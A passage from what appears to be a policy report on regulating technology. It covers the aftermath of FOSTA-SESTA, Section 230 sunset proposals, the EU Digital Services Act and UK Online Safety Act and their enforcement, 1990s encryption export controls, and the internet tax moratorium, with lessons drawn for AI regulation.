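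These figures can't be generalised to all sex workers. The collective recruited online respondents through Twitter and a coalition that wants to decriminalise sex work, so people angry about the law were probably more likely to take part. At least 17 of the 98 lived outside the United States. The survey could also understate the harm, because it was online and missed anyone who had lost internet access, the people the closures may have hurt most. The survey also provides little information about victims under a trafficker's control, who were unlikely to see it. Its accounts of lost income are still credible, since the sites had closed and most respondents lived mainly on sex work.

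### What supporters gained in court

Supporters can fairly object that counting federal charges leaves out civil lawsuits. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court let three women who said traffickers had recruited them through Facebook and Instagram pursue claims under a state trafficking law, and it cited the 2018 amendment as a sign of what Congress wanted. It dismissed their negligence claims. Later that year the owner of Pornhub settled a suit brought under the federal trafficking statute by 50 women who said a company had tricked or coerced them into appearing in pornographic videos. The settlement left open how much the new exception would have helped them at trial.

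In *Doe v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit limited such suits. Victims and their parents said that Reddit had repeatedly failed to keep sexual images of children off its forums while earning money from advertising there. The court held that the exception applies only if the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, and that tolerating forums where criminals posted was not enough. Supporters had hoped the exception would also reach careless companies.

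Judges also narrowed the criminal offence. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual-rights group, challenged the law under the First Amendment, alongside the Internet Archive, Human Rights Watch and a massage therapist who could no longer advertise on Craigslist. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld the law but read "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting prostitution. On that reading, arguing for legalising sex work or publishing safety advice is not a crime.

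### Why websites withdrew so broadly

Craigslist had to decide without the two rulings, which came more than four years after it closed its personals in 2018. It said it could not take the risk without endangering all its other services. Other sites also restricted their services. The Erotic Review, the largest site for reviews of escorts, blocked American visitors, and VerifyHim, which helped sex workers check clients, removed some of its tools.

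An example shows why this was rational. Suppose a dating section earns a website $1 million a year, and its lawyers estimate a 1 percent chance each year of a case that would cost $200 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so the company should close the section even if nearly all its advertisements are lawful. The company doesn't bear the loss to users who valued the service.

This was probably worse because the exception came so late. Craigslist had run its personals for years without much need to know who was posting. A company that had always faced liability might have charged for advertisements or checked identities from the beginning. Once a free service exists, closing it costs far less than adding such checks.

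But not every company withdrew. Facebook, which had supported the bill, did not shut down its groups or private messages. Companies are most likely to withdraw broadly when a service earns little and much of its content is legally risky, as with the personals, which Zeng and colleagues say were dominated by commercial sex advertisements.

The sex workers hurt by the change had little influence over it. Selling sex is illegal in almost all of the United States, so they take a risk by lobbying openly. In 2019 Wyden and two other senators proposed a federal study of how the law had affected sex workers, and had to reintroduce the bill in 2022. Sex workers abroad had even less influence. New Zealand decriminalised sex work in 2003, yet Tichenor reports in *'I've Never Been So Exploited'* that the loss of Backpage drove many sex workers there back to the streets or brothels and helped one advertising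 site become dominant.

### The Sunset Section 230 Act

In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators, led by Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, proposed a much larger change. Their Sunset Section 230 Act would repeal the whole statute after two years. *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from Durbin's office, shows that the sponsors support it for different reasons. Durbin wants to protect children from exploitation, while Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wants to stop companies from censoring conservatives.

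Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wants a delayed repeal to make technology companies negotiate under threat of losing their immunity altogether. Under the bill, deadlock in Congress would end the immunity instead of preserving it, so companies would need a new law more than their critics would.

This could work only if Congress passed the bill and companies then believed Congress would let the deadline arrive. If Congress failed to agree on a replacement, the *Stratton Oakmont* rule that penalised moderation could return. Experts cited by The Washington Times (2026) warn that platforms might respond by removing too much content or by giving up moderation.

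Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a House bill the same week that would end Section 230 on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. She said in her office's *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act* (2025) that "Congress commits legislative malpractice" when it grants broad authority without an end date. Her point fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, but an end date is much harder to add once an industry depends on the law.

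Neither bill has moved far. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* still listed no further action in June 2026. Cruz, the committee's chairman, said at its March hearing that full repeal could lead platforms to censor more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* (2026). Brian Schatz called opposition to any reform at all "preposterous" but also preferred careful changes over repeal. The witnesses agreed that full repeal would be worse than the present law. One of them, Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed keeping the immunity only for platforms that meet requirements on transparency, privacy and interoperability with competing services. Her proposal would turn Section 230 into a safe harbour, but senators would still have to agree on the conditions.

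### The Take It Down Act

All the witnesses favoured narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. This law leaves the text of Section 230 alone. It makes it a crime to publish sexual images of a person without consent, and gives platforms a specific duty:

1. The person shown, or someone acting for that person, sends the platform a signed request identifying the image.
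2. The platform removes the image within 48 hours and makes reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.
3. If it fails to do so, the FTC can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. The law's requirements are much clearer than FOSTA-SESTA's, so a company has less reason to close a whole service. The law also creates no new right for victims to sue platforms, which made it easier for the industry to accept. Meta, Google and TikTok supported it.

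Like FOSTA-SESTA, however, the law protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. It has no counter-notice process like the one in copyright law, so a person whose lawful post is taken down has no statutory way to get it restored. Someone could use a false request to suppress a news photograph or lawful pornography, and a platform with 48 hours to decide would have little reason to refuse.

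## How did Europe and Britain regulate platforms after they had grown large?

The European Union also left platforms mostly alone in their early years. In 2000 it conditionally shielded websites from liability and barred member states from requiring them to get licences. Comprehensive laws came much later, with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023. Regulators have since issued large fines and forced some changes to products, but there is little evidence yet that users are safer.

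### The E-Commerce Directive of 2000

Much of the E-Commerce Directive, which the EU adopted in June 2000, resembled the Clinton White House's Framework:

- Governments could not make a company get permission before it offered a service online.
- A service answered mainly to the law of the member state where it was established.
- Governments could not require hosts to monitor everything their users posted.
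- A host was not liable for a user's illegal material if it did not know about it and removed it promptly once it did.

The rule for hosts is close to the distributor rule that *Zeran* abolished in America, so the dentist in the earlier example could sue a European host under national law if it ignored her complaint. The directive did not give authors a right to have a truthful post restored after a host removed it, so hosts had a reason to delete posts when in doubt.

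Comparisons of Europe with the United States usually overstate how much Europe regulated the early internet. Europe had stricter rules on personal data, but in 2001 someone could open a message board in either Paris or New York without a licence or safety review.

Some member states later added their own rules. In 2017 Germany gave large social networks 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a single law in December 2020, partly to prevent a patchwork of national ones. American technology companies likewise object to a patchwork of state AI laws. The EU, however, replaced the national rules with detailed duties, and Carson wants Congress to make the same exchange.

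### How the Digital Services Act works

The DSA kept the existing liability protection for hosts. It also kept the ban on general monitoring and does not define illegal content, according to a copy of the Commission's questions and answers in Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act*. Other EU and national laws define it.

The act also avoids the problem that *Stratton Oakmont* created in America, because a host does not lose its protection just for voluntarily looking for illegal posts. Hosts must give people a way to report material and must explain removals, and platforms must let users appeal. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform-specific duties.

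The heaviest duties apply only to the largest services:

1. A platform publishes its number of EU users every six months. If the monthly average reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the Commission designates it as "very large". The first 19 services, which European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) lists, included Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia.
2. Four months later, the platform has to start assessing the risks its service creates, and it must do so every year. The law firm Allen & Overy says the definition includes "almost any systemic risk imaginable", from illegal content to election manipulation.
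3. The platform must reduce those risks, for instance by changing how it recommends posts.
4. An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks its compliance every year.
5. Researchers approved by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study the risks.
6. The Commission can investigate, accept binding commitments, or fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $200 billion, the maximum is $12 billion.

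A service that stays below the threshold for a year loses its designation, according to the law's text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The most expensive duties apply only to designated services, so a start-up can grow for years before it has to meet them.

The duties are also general enough to cover products that did not exist when the EU wrote them. The EU adopted the DSA a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and it puts ChatGPT's monthly EU users at 159.1 million.

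### How the Online Safety Act works

Britain's law imposes duties of care on online services. A service must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use the service, it must also protect them from content such as pornography and material that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice describing suitable measures. A company that follows them counts as complying, so the codes work as a safe harbour.

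Sites that allow pornography must use "highly effective" age checks, such as matching a visitor's face to an identity document. Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Online Safety Act has no general exemption for small services. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran about 300 small forums, including one for London cyclists, announced plans to close them because the law might make their operator personally liable. Ofcom would have been very unlikely to fine a cycling forum £18 million, but an unpaid volunteer has even less reason than Craigslist had to accept a small risk of a ruinous penalty.

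### The Commission's fines

By 6 November 2026 the European Commission had recorded three fines under the DSA, totalling €870 million.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fined | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | July 2026 | €550 million |

X had sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, which the Commission considered deceptive. X's public archive of advertisements was also unreliable (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In the third breach, X had obstructed researchers' access to public data (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the problems.

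The fines on Temu and AliExpress, two Chinese-owned marketplaces, concerned illegal goods. The Commission found that AliExpress had left unsafe toys and counterfeits on sale for weeks after somebody flagged them, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*. AliExpress had also failed to compare its number of moderators with their workload. The Commission reduced the fine partly because the law was new. Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million* reported that AliExpress appeared set to appeal.

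The Commission has moved more slowly on the harms to young people that dominate the American lawsuits. It opened its main case against TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it reached a preliminary finding that endless scrolling and autoplay encourage compulsive use, and said TikTok needed to change the "basic design of its service". TikTok called this "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. In November 2026 the Commission added a preliminary finding that TikTok's algorithm draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos on subjects such as sadness and body image, according to ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. A preliminary finding is an accusation the company can still answer, and TikTok had paid no DSA fine by then.

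Meta had not paid such a fine either. On 30 November the Commission accepted Meta's commitment to make illegal content easier to report, according to *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (EUbusiness, 2026). Three days later, it accused Meta of failing to protect users from millions of scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

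### Ofcom's fines

Ofcom opened its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) in January 2025, and the programme has concentrated on small services. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, gave a parliamentary committee the results in October 2026. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million in total on 11 providers, but Griffiths (2026) acknowledged in *Online Safety Act* that only two providers had paid. They paid £135,000 between them, less than 2 percent of the total.

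Most of the companies are abroad and have no British assets to seize. Some have deliberately registered in places that require little information about owners. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to stop doing business with it, but an unpaid fine alone is not sufficient grounds. The message board 4chan has openly resisted the law, and in early 2026 Ofcom provisionally found it in breach, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines Kick, threatens 4chan as OSA enforcement steadily dials up*.

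Unpaid fines may still have changed behaviour. One porn site introduced age checks before Ofcom fined its owner £730,000 in September (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom later fined four providers a total of £875,000, and all the affected sites had blocked British visitors, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*. Griffiths expects large firms to pay more readily because they have British assets.

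### Is there less harm?

Fines, risk reports and audits are outputs of regulation, and they don't show whether users are safer.

Britain's ten most popular porn sites all now comply with its age-check rules, according to Ofcom's count in Biometric Update's *Ofcom fines geoblocked porn site, signaling tougher age assurance enforcement*. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, says the site's traffic fell by 77 percent. But the use of virtual private networks, which can make a British visitor appear to be in another country, almost doubled. In June 2026, Pornhub found that sites without proper checks held seven of the top ten search results for "free porn".

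Aylo has a commercial interest in showing that the law failed, and in September Ofcom (2026) began investigating whether Pornhub's own checks complied. Independent research on similar laws in American states gives Aylo's complaint some support. David Lang and colleagues found in 2025 that searches for the largest site that complied fell 51 percent, while those for a large site that did not comply rose 48 percent. None of these figures separate children from adults. Younger children who used to come across pornography by accident may now be safer, even if determined 16-year-olds find other sites.

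Evidence about the DSA is more limited. Platforms have filed billions of records of their moderation decisions in a public database, but a rise in removals could mean better moderation or more illegal posts. Effects on mental health will be particularly hard to detect, since even quitting a platform produced small average changes in the experiments described earlier.

### Court rulings and age limits

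European judges have also narrowed hosts' protection from liability. In 2018 a user of a Romanian site owned by Russmedia posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Russmedia was partly responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement, and could not use the protection for hosts against that claim. Under the ruling, such a site must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the advertiser is the person described.

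The facts closely resemble Kenneth Zeran's, but the Court reached the opposite result, which would have helped him. However, a site probably cannot find sensitive advertisements without examining all of them, and that comes close to the general monitoring that EU law forbids. The Court has not made clear how far the duty extends beyond classified advertising.

Some politicians now prefer to keep children off social media. Australia set a minimum age of 16 in December 2025, and within weeks its regulator reported that platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. The European Parliament had called for the same age in a non-binding resolution in November 2025, and the lower house of the French parliament voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. With an age limit, regulators don't have to prove which features are harmful, but teenagers lose whatever they gain from the services.

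### American pressure and European critics

The US government treats the DSA as an attack on American companies and on free speech. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The following July, American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that President Trump announced one three days later, after the EU had fined Google under a different law. Such an investigation can lead to tariffs.

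The EU tried to gain time through talks, according to a Politico report translated in iPress.ua's *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться*. On 28 November, in Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), Trump's supporters were still urging him to open the investigation formally. The article accuses Europe of punishing American companies for outperforming its own. The DSA's fines do not fit that accusation well, since €750 million of the €870 million fell on the two Chinese marketplaces, though American firms have paid far more under EU competition law.

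Pressure may have made the Commission more timid. It announced its fine against X in a press release on a Friday afternoon but did not publish the decision. Republicans on a US House committee published it instead. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, argues that this secrecy made it harder to rebut claims that the EU was censoring speech. The Commission replied that publication might discourage companies from cooperating.

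Other critics say that rules like these hold European companies back. Europe had produced few large platforms before the DSA was adopted in 2022, so the law can't have caused that shortage, but it does burden some of Europe's existing platforms. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, reports that only 26.8 million of its monthly users see other sellers' content, well below the threshold. The Commission designated it anyway, and an EU court rejected Zalando's challenge in 2025 because the company could not show which customers had seen those sellers' goods.

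### Hindsight and delay

Waiting gave European regulators better evidence. Nobody in 2000 could have written a sensible rule about paid verification badges or recommended videos. By the time of the X case, the Commission could calculate that reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each verification application, a figure from the decision cited in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). Legislators also knew which companies mattered and could impose the expensive duties on them.

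Regulating platforms after they had grown large took years. Britain's government proposed its law in April 2019, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. The European Commission made its first preliminary finding on addictive design 22 years after Facebook opened.

Waiting also made the products harder to change, as Collingridge predicted. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that gave people rewards for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it promised not to bring them back. TikTok could easily give up a new feature in two countries, but in November 2026 it was still defending its main product, endless recommended video.

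The American states also acted against Meta after it had grown large. Their August settlement with the company will cost it billions of dollars, far more financial pressure than the DSA had yet put on it.

The European record is still evidence against Carson's prediction that the first law on an industry tends to be the last major one. The EU kept its early liability shield, added duties for platforms, and passed the DSA within two years of the Commission's proposal, when the platforms were already enormous. But most of those platforms were foreign, so European politicians had fewer local jobs and investors to worry about than Congress does when it regulates companies based in California.

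## Were the encryption rules of the 1990s a case of regulating too early?

The encryption rules of the 1990s were only partly a case of regulating too early. The US government restricted encryption before most Americans had been online, and it had withdrawn most of the restrictions by January 2000. But the rules failed mainly because they put fixed limits on software that anyone could copy, and waiting a few years would not have solved that problem.

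Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, mostly governments and armies used it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. This made encryption practical for online shopping and banking, and it worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

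### The Clipper Chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at the company, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. The Clinton administration announced the alternative, the Clipper Chip, on 16 April 1993. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described it as part of a voluntary programme.

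The chip was meant to give the public strong encryption that investigators could still read:

1. The chip encrypted each call with a secret NSA cipher.
2. Every chip also had a permanent key of its own. The government kept a copy, an arrangement called key escrow, and split it between two federal agencies so that neither could use it alone.
3. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra block of data containing the key to that call, itself encrypted with the chip's permanent key.
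4. Investigators with legal authority could record the call, obtain both halves of the permanent key and use them to recover the key to the call.

Hardly anyone outside the government liked the plan. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that supports strong encryption, reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Diffie objected that escrow forced people to trust a third party with their keys, which his method had made unnecessary. Companies disliked depending on a single supplier, and some feared that the government would later ban other kinds of encryption. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

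In 1994 Blaze found a flaw in the escrow mechanism. A Clipper device decrypted a message only if the extra block of data came with it, but its check for false blocks was weak. A determined user could supply a false block that passed and use the NSA's strong cipher while locking out investigators.

The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not expose anyone's messages to eavesdroppers. It added that exploiting the flaw took too long for a telephone call, about 28 minutes by Blaze's own estimate, and that people who wanted to avoid surveillance would find it simpler to use a different device. All of this was true, but in making the last point the government conceded Leahy's objection.

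AT&T was the only company to make a full Clipper product, which sold for over $1,000. By 1996 the proposal was dead, according to the digital rights group EFF. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow. Blaze thinks the chip would have failed anyway, because it required special hardware when software was making encryption almost free, and because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* instead attributes the failure to the industry's warning that key escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. That warning may explain why officials later gave up on escrow in general, but the price is enough to explain why few people bought the chip.

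### Encryption as a munition

Unlike Clipper, which was voluntary, the export controls were mandatory. American companies could sell any encryption at home, but the law treated strong encryption for export as a munition and required a State Department licence. These controls were much older than the commercial internet. Until 1983 every export of encryption needed an individual licence, so Washington was applying old encryption rules to a new industry.

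From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, according to the National Research Council's chapter *Export Controls* (1996). Banks could get permission for stronger products, and American companies' foreign subsidiaries usually could too. The administration also used the controls to promote the Clipper escrow chip. In February 1994 the White House announced procedures that would let companies export products containing the chip to most countries.

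The controls weakened security inside the United States too. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but foreigners could download the free internet version, so Netscape limited that version to 40-bit keys. Most Americans also chose the download because it was more convenient. Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the National Research Council expected that many would not. Marketing and supporting two versions of a program cost much more than writing the second version.

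### How fast the limits aged

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who doesn't know the key can try every possible key. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so finding it this way takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, searching every key would take:

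| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 41 bits | 2.2 trillion | 31 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,750 years |
| 80 bits, as in Clipper | 1.2 trillion trillion | 46 billion years |

Damien Doligez, a French researcher, had already broken a message from Netscape's order form encrypted with a 40-bit key the previous summer, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

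In May 1996 the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* recommended letting companies export products with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government had approved in the 1970s. The council judged that DES met most commercial needs, but that judgment was soon outdated. By June 1997 volunteers had found a 56-bit key by pooling thousands of computers over the internet. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

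EFF's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, over 100,000 times as many as the student's computer two and a half years earlier. Ordinary computers had not improved nearly that much. If their speed doubled every 18 months, they would need 24 years of improvement to search keys 16 bits longer in the same time. EFF had used chips built only to search for DES keys, so anyone who set the limit by the speed of ordinary computers would have set it far too low. Specialists had expected such machines, and in January 1996 Blaze, Diffie and five others recommended keys of at least 75 bits.

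The council expected any limit to become outdated, so it wanted the government to raise the permitted strength periodically, which was better advice than its choice of 56 bits.

### What the security agencies gained and lost

The agencies had a more reasonable case than the failure of Clipper suggests. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread but wanted to delay it. They pointed out that much of the foreign traffic the agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. Licensing also gave the agencies a close look at new products.

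Critics answered that foreigners could already get encryption elsewhere. By March 1996 a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. But the foreign products were not necessarily good substitutes for American ones. The National Research Council examined brochures and manuals for some of them and found many weaknesses; one product accepted a single-character key. Most people also use whatever encryption comes with their software, and few foreign companies offered software with encryption built in.

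The council therefore concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. It could not say by how much, because few people used encryption in the United States either, and major powers designed their own ciphers. It still recommended relaxing the controls because it judged that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the harm to intelligence and police work. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, so it is hard to attribute this view only to their not having seen the secret evidence.

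Blaze offers some evidence that the police lost little afterwards. Investigators encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official report for 2010, and it did not stop them from recovering evidence in any of those cases. He explains that they could usually get a readable copy from a computer at one end of the conversation.

The 2010 figure probably understates what the agencies lost, though the public can't tell by how much. It leaves out foreign intelligence, the main purpose of the export controls, and it predates Apple's decision in 2014 to encrypt iPhones by default. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said such features would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law".

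### Bernstein and the end of the controls

The controls also restricted publication. In 1994 officials ruled that Philip Karn, an engineer, could freely export a textbook containing complete encryption programs but needed a licence to export the same programs on a disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The following year, a federal judge in San Francisco held that source code, the text programmers write, is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1, holding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court then withdrew the decision so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the regulations before they reached a decision.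 *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appellate precedent. The Sixth Circuit did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

The administration relaxed the export rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they committed to adding a way to recover keys. In September 1998, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that companies could export retail products with keys of any length, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. The government still reviewed such products once before export and kept its embargoes on hostile countries.

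Kehl and colleagues credit pressure from companies and campaigners. *Bernstein* and the public code-breaking probably helped too, but nobody can separate the effects of the three because they all came within a few years of each other.

### FREAK and Logjam

Some damage outlasted the rules. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s programmers built both strong ciphers and weak "export-grade" ones into their software, so that it could also communicate with exported products. After 2000 nobody needed the weak ciphers, but widely used toolkits kept the code for them, as the security blog Naked Security explains.

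In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited these leftovers, FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a server could trick them into using export-grade encryption and then break it. The weak part was a 512-bit number used to agree on a key. It is longer than the 40-bit keys discussed above, but this kind of number can be attacked with mathematical shortcuts.

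*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers found and tested the Logjam attack. They scanned the million most popular web domains in March 2015 and found that 8.4 percent of the 539,000 with secure sites, or about 45,000, still accepted the export-grade method that Logjam exploits. Most of these sites used one of two 512-bit numbers. After a week of calculation for each number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by refusing such short numbers.

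Programmers share the blame because they had 15 years to delete the old code, and the Logjam attack also depended on a design flaw in the web's security protocol. But without the export rules, programmers would have had little reason to write deliberately weak ciphers, which remained in software even after the rules were repealed.

### Thresholds, model weights and chips

AI proposals also often use fixed numbers, such as the FRONTIER Act's threshold for the computing used in training. The 40-bit limit became too strict as computers improved, because the products it allowed no longer protected anyone. A training threshold can become too loose as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. It can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper and more developers cross it. For both reasons, officials should be able to change the threshold without a new law, as the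 National Research Council recommended for encryption in 1996.

The Biden administration tried to control exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of some of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It also limited exports of advanced chips. The rule exempted weights that were already published and closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the limit would have risen as open models improved. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so there is no evidence of whether these controls would have worked.

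In one respect, model weights are easier to control than encryption was, because the developer of a closed model has commercial reasons to keep them secret, whereas Netscape wanted everyone to have its browser. But once somebody publishes or steals the weights, people can copy them as easily as a browser. Bernstein's First Amendment argument may also be weaker for weights, because programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

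Chips are easier to control than software because nobody can download a chip and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. In 1996, the National Research Council likewise found that export controls had been reasonably effective for encryption hardware but were easier to evade with software.

Buyers can still evade chip controls. American officials have investigated Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, over suspected smuggling, and Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to a list that restricts their access to American technology. Chinese developers also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that Commerce addressed in an interim rule a week before the listing. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026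 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but none had been shipped.

### Why Washington could reverse the rules

The encryption controls are evidence against the view that early regulation is always hard to undo. Clinton and his agencies could relax them without a vote in Congress, and the country's largest software companies wanted them removed. Section 230 is harder to change because only Congress can repeal it and the companies it protects want to keep it.

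Not every rule is unpopular with the whole industry, though. Large developers might defend a licensing system for AI if it kept out smaller competitors. Rules are also harder to undo when Congress writes them into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If it passed, a president who thought the ban a mistake could not end it by changing an agency's rules, as Clinton did with encryption.

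## What does the internet tax moratorium show about a pause on state AI laws?

The 1998 ban on internet taxes began as a three-year pause, and Congress renewed it eight times before making it permanent in 2016. The ban is a weak precedent for the broad pause on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025, because it blocked only a few kinds of tax and left nearly all other state laws in place.

### What the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred

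The act stopped states and local governments from imposing three kinds of tax:

- Taxes on internet access, such as sales tax on the monthly fee a household pays its internet provider. At a sales tax rate of 6 percent, a household with a $50 bill saves $3 a month.
- Multiple taxes, where two states tax the same online sale and neither gives credit for the tax paid to the other. A state, a county and a city could still each tax a sale.
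- Discriminatory taxes, such as a higher rate on a book from a website than on the same book from a shop.

Ordinary sales tax still applied to goods people bought online. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) explains that people often confuse the act with a separate dispute over who had to collect that tax. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision, a state could require only retailers with a physical presence there to collect it. Buyers from other retailers were supposed to pay the state themselves, but few did. Much of online shops' tax advantage came from that decision, which the Court overruled in 2018, rather than from the act.

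Even this narrow law caused disputes about its meaning. By 2004 some states were taxing DSL as a telephone service while leaving cable internet untaxed, so Congress rewrote the definition of internet access. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a tax-collection rule that covered online advertising contracts but not similar ones in print and broadcasting. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court let Chicago apply its 9 percent amusement tax to streaming services. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) concludes that state courts have read the ban narrowly.

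### From three years to permanence

| Year | Ban extended to | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1 October 2001 | States that already taxed access could continue |
| 2001 | 1 November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | 1 November 2007 | Ban covers DSL but not internet telephone calls |
| 2007 | 1 November 2014 | States that had repealed their old taxes could not revive them |
| 2014 (two laws) | 11 December 2014, then 1 October 2015 | None |
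| 2015 (three laws) | 11 December 2015, 22 December 2015, then 1 October 2016 | None |
| 2016 | No end date | Remaining state taxes on access must end by 30 June 2020 |

Congress meant the moratorium's first three years to give a commission time to study internet taxes and report back, according to GAO's *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006). It renewed the ban in 2001 without other changes. The ban lapsed in November 2003, after the House had voted to make it permanent, and Congress restored it retroactively a year later. Most of the later extensions were part of large spending bills. The permanent ban was part of a trade bill that the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to Schreiber's *Ban on state and local internet tax*.

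Thirteen states already taxed internet access in 1998, and a grandfather clause let them continue. Several gave up their taxes voluntarily. In 2016, Schreiber counted six states that still taxed access. The Congressional Research Service counted seven, including North Dakota, which had already voted to end its tax. The clause expired on 30 June 2020.

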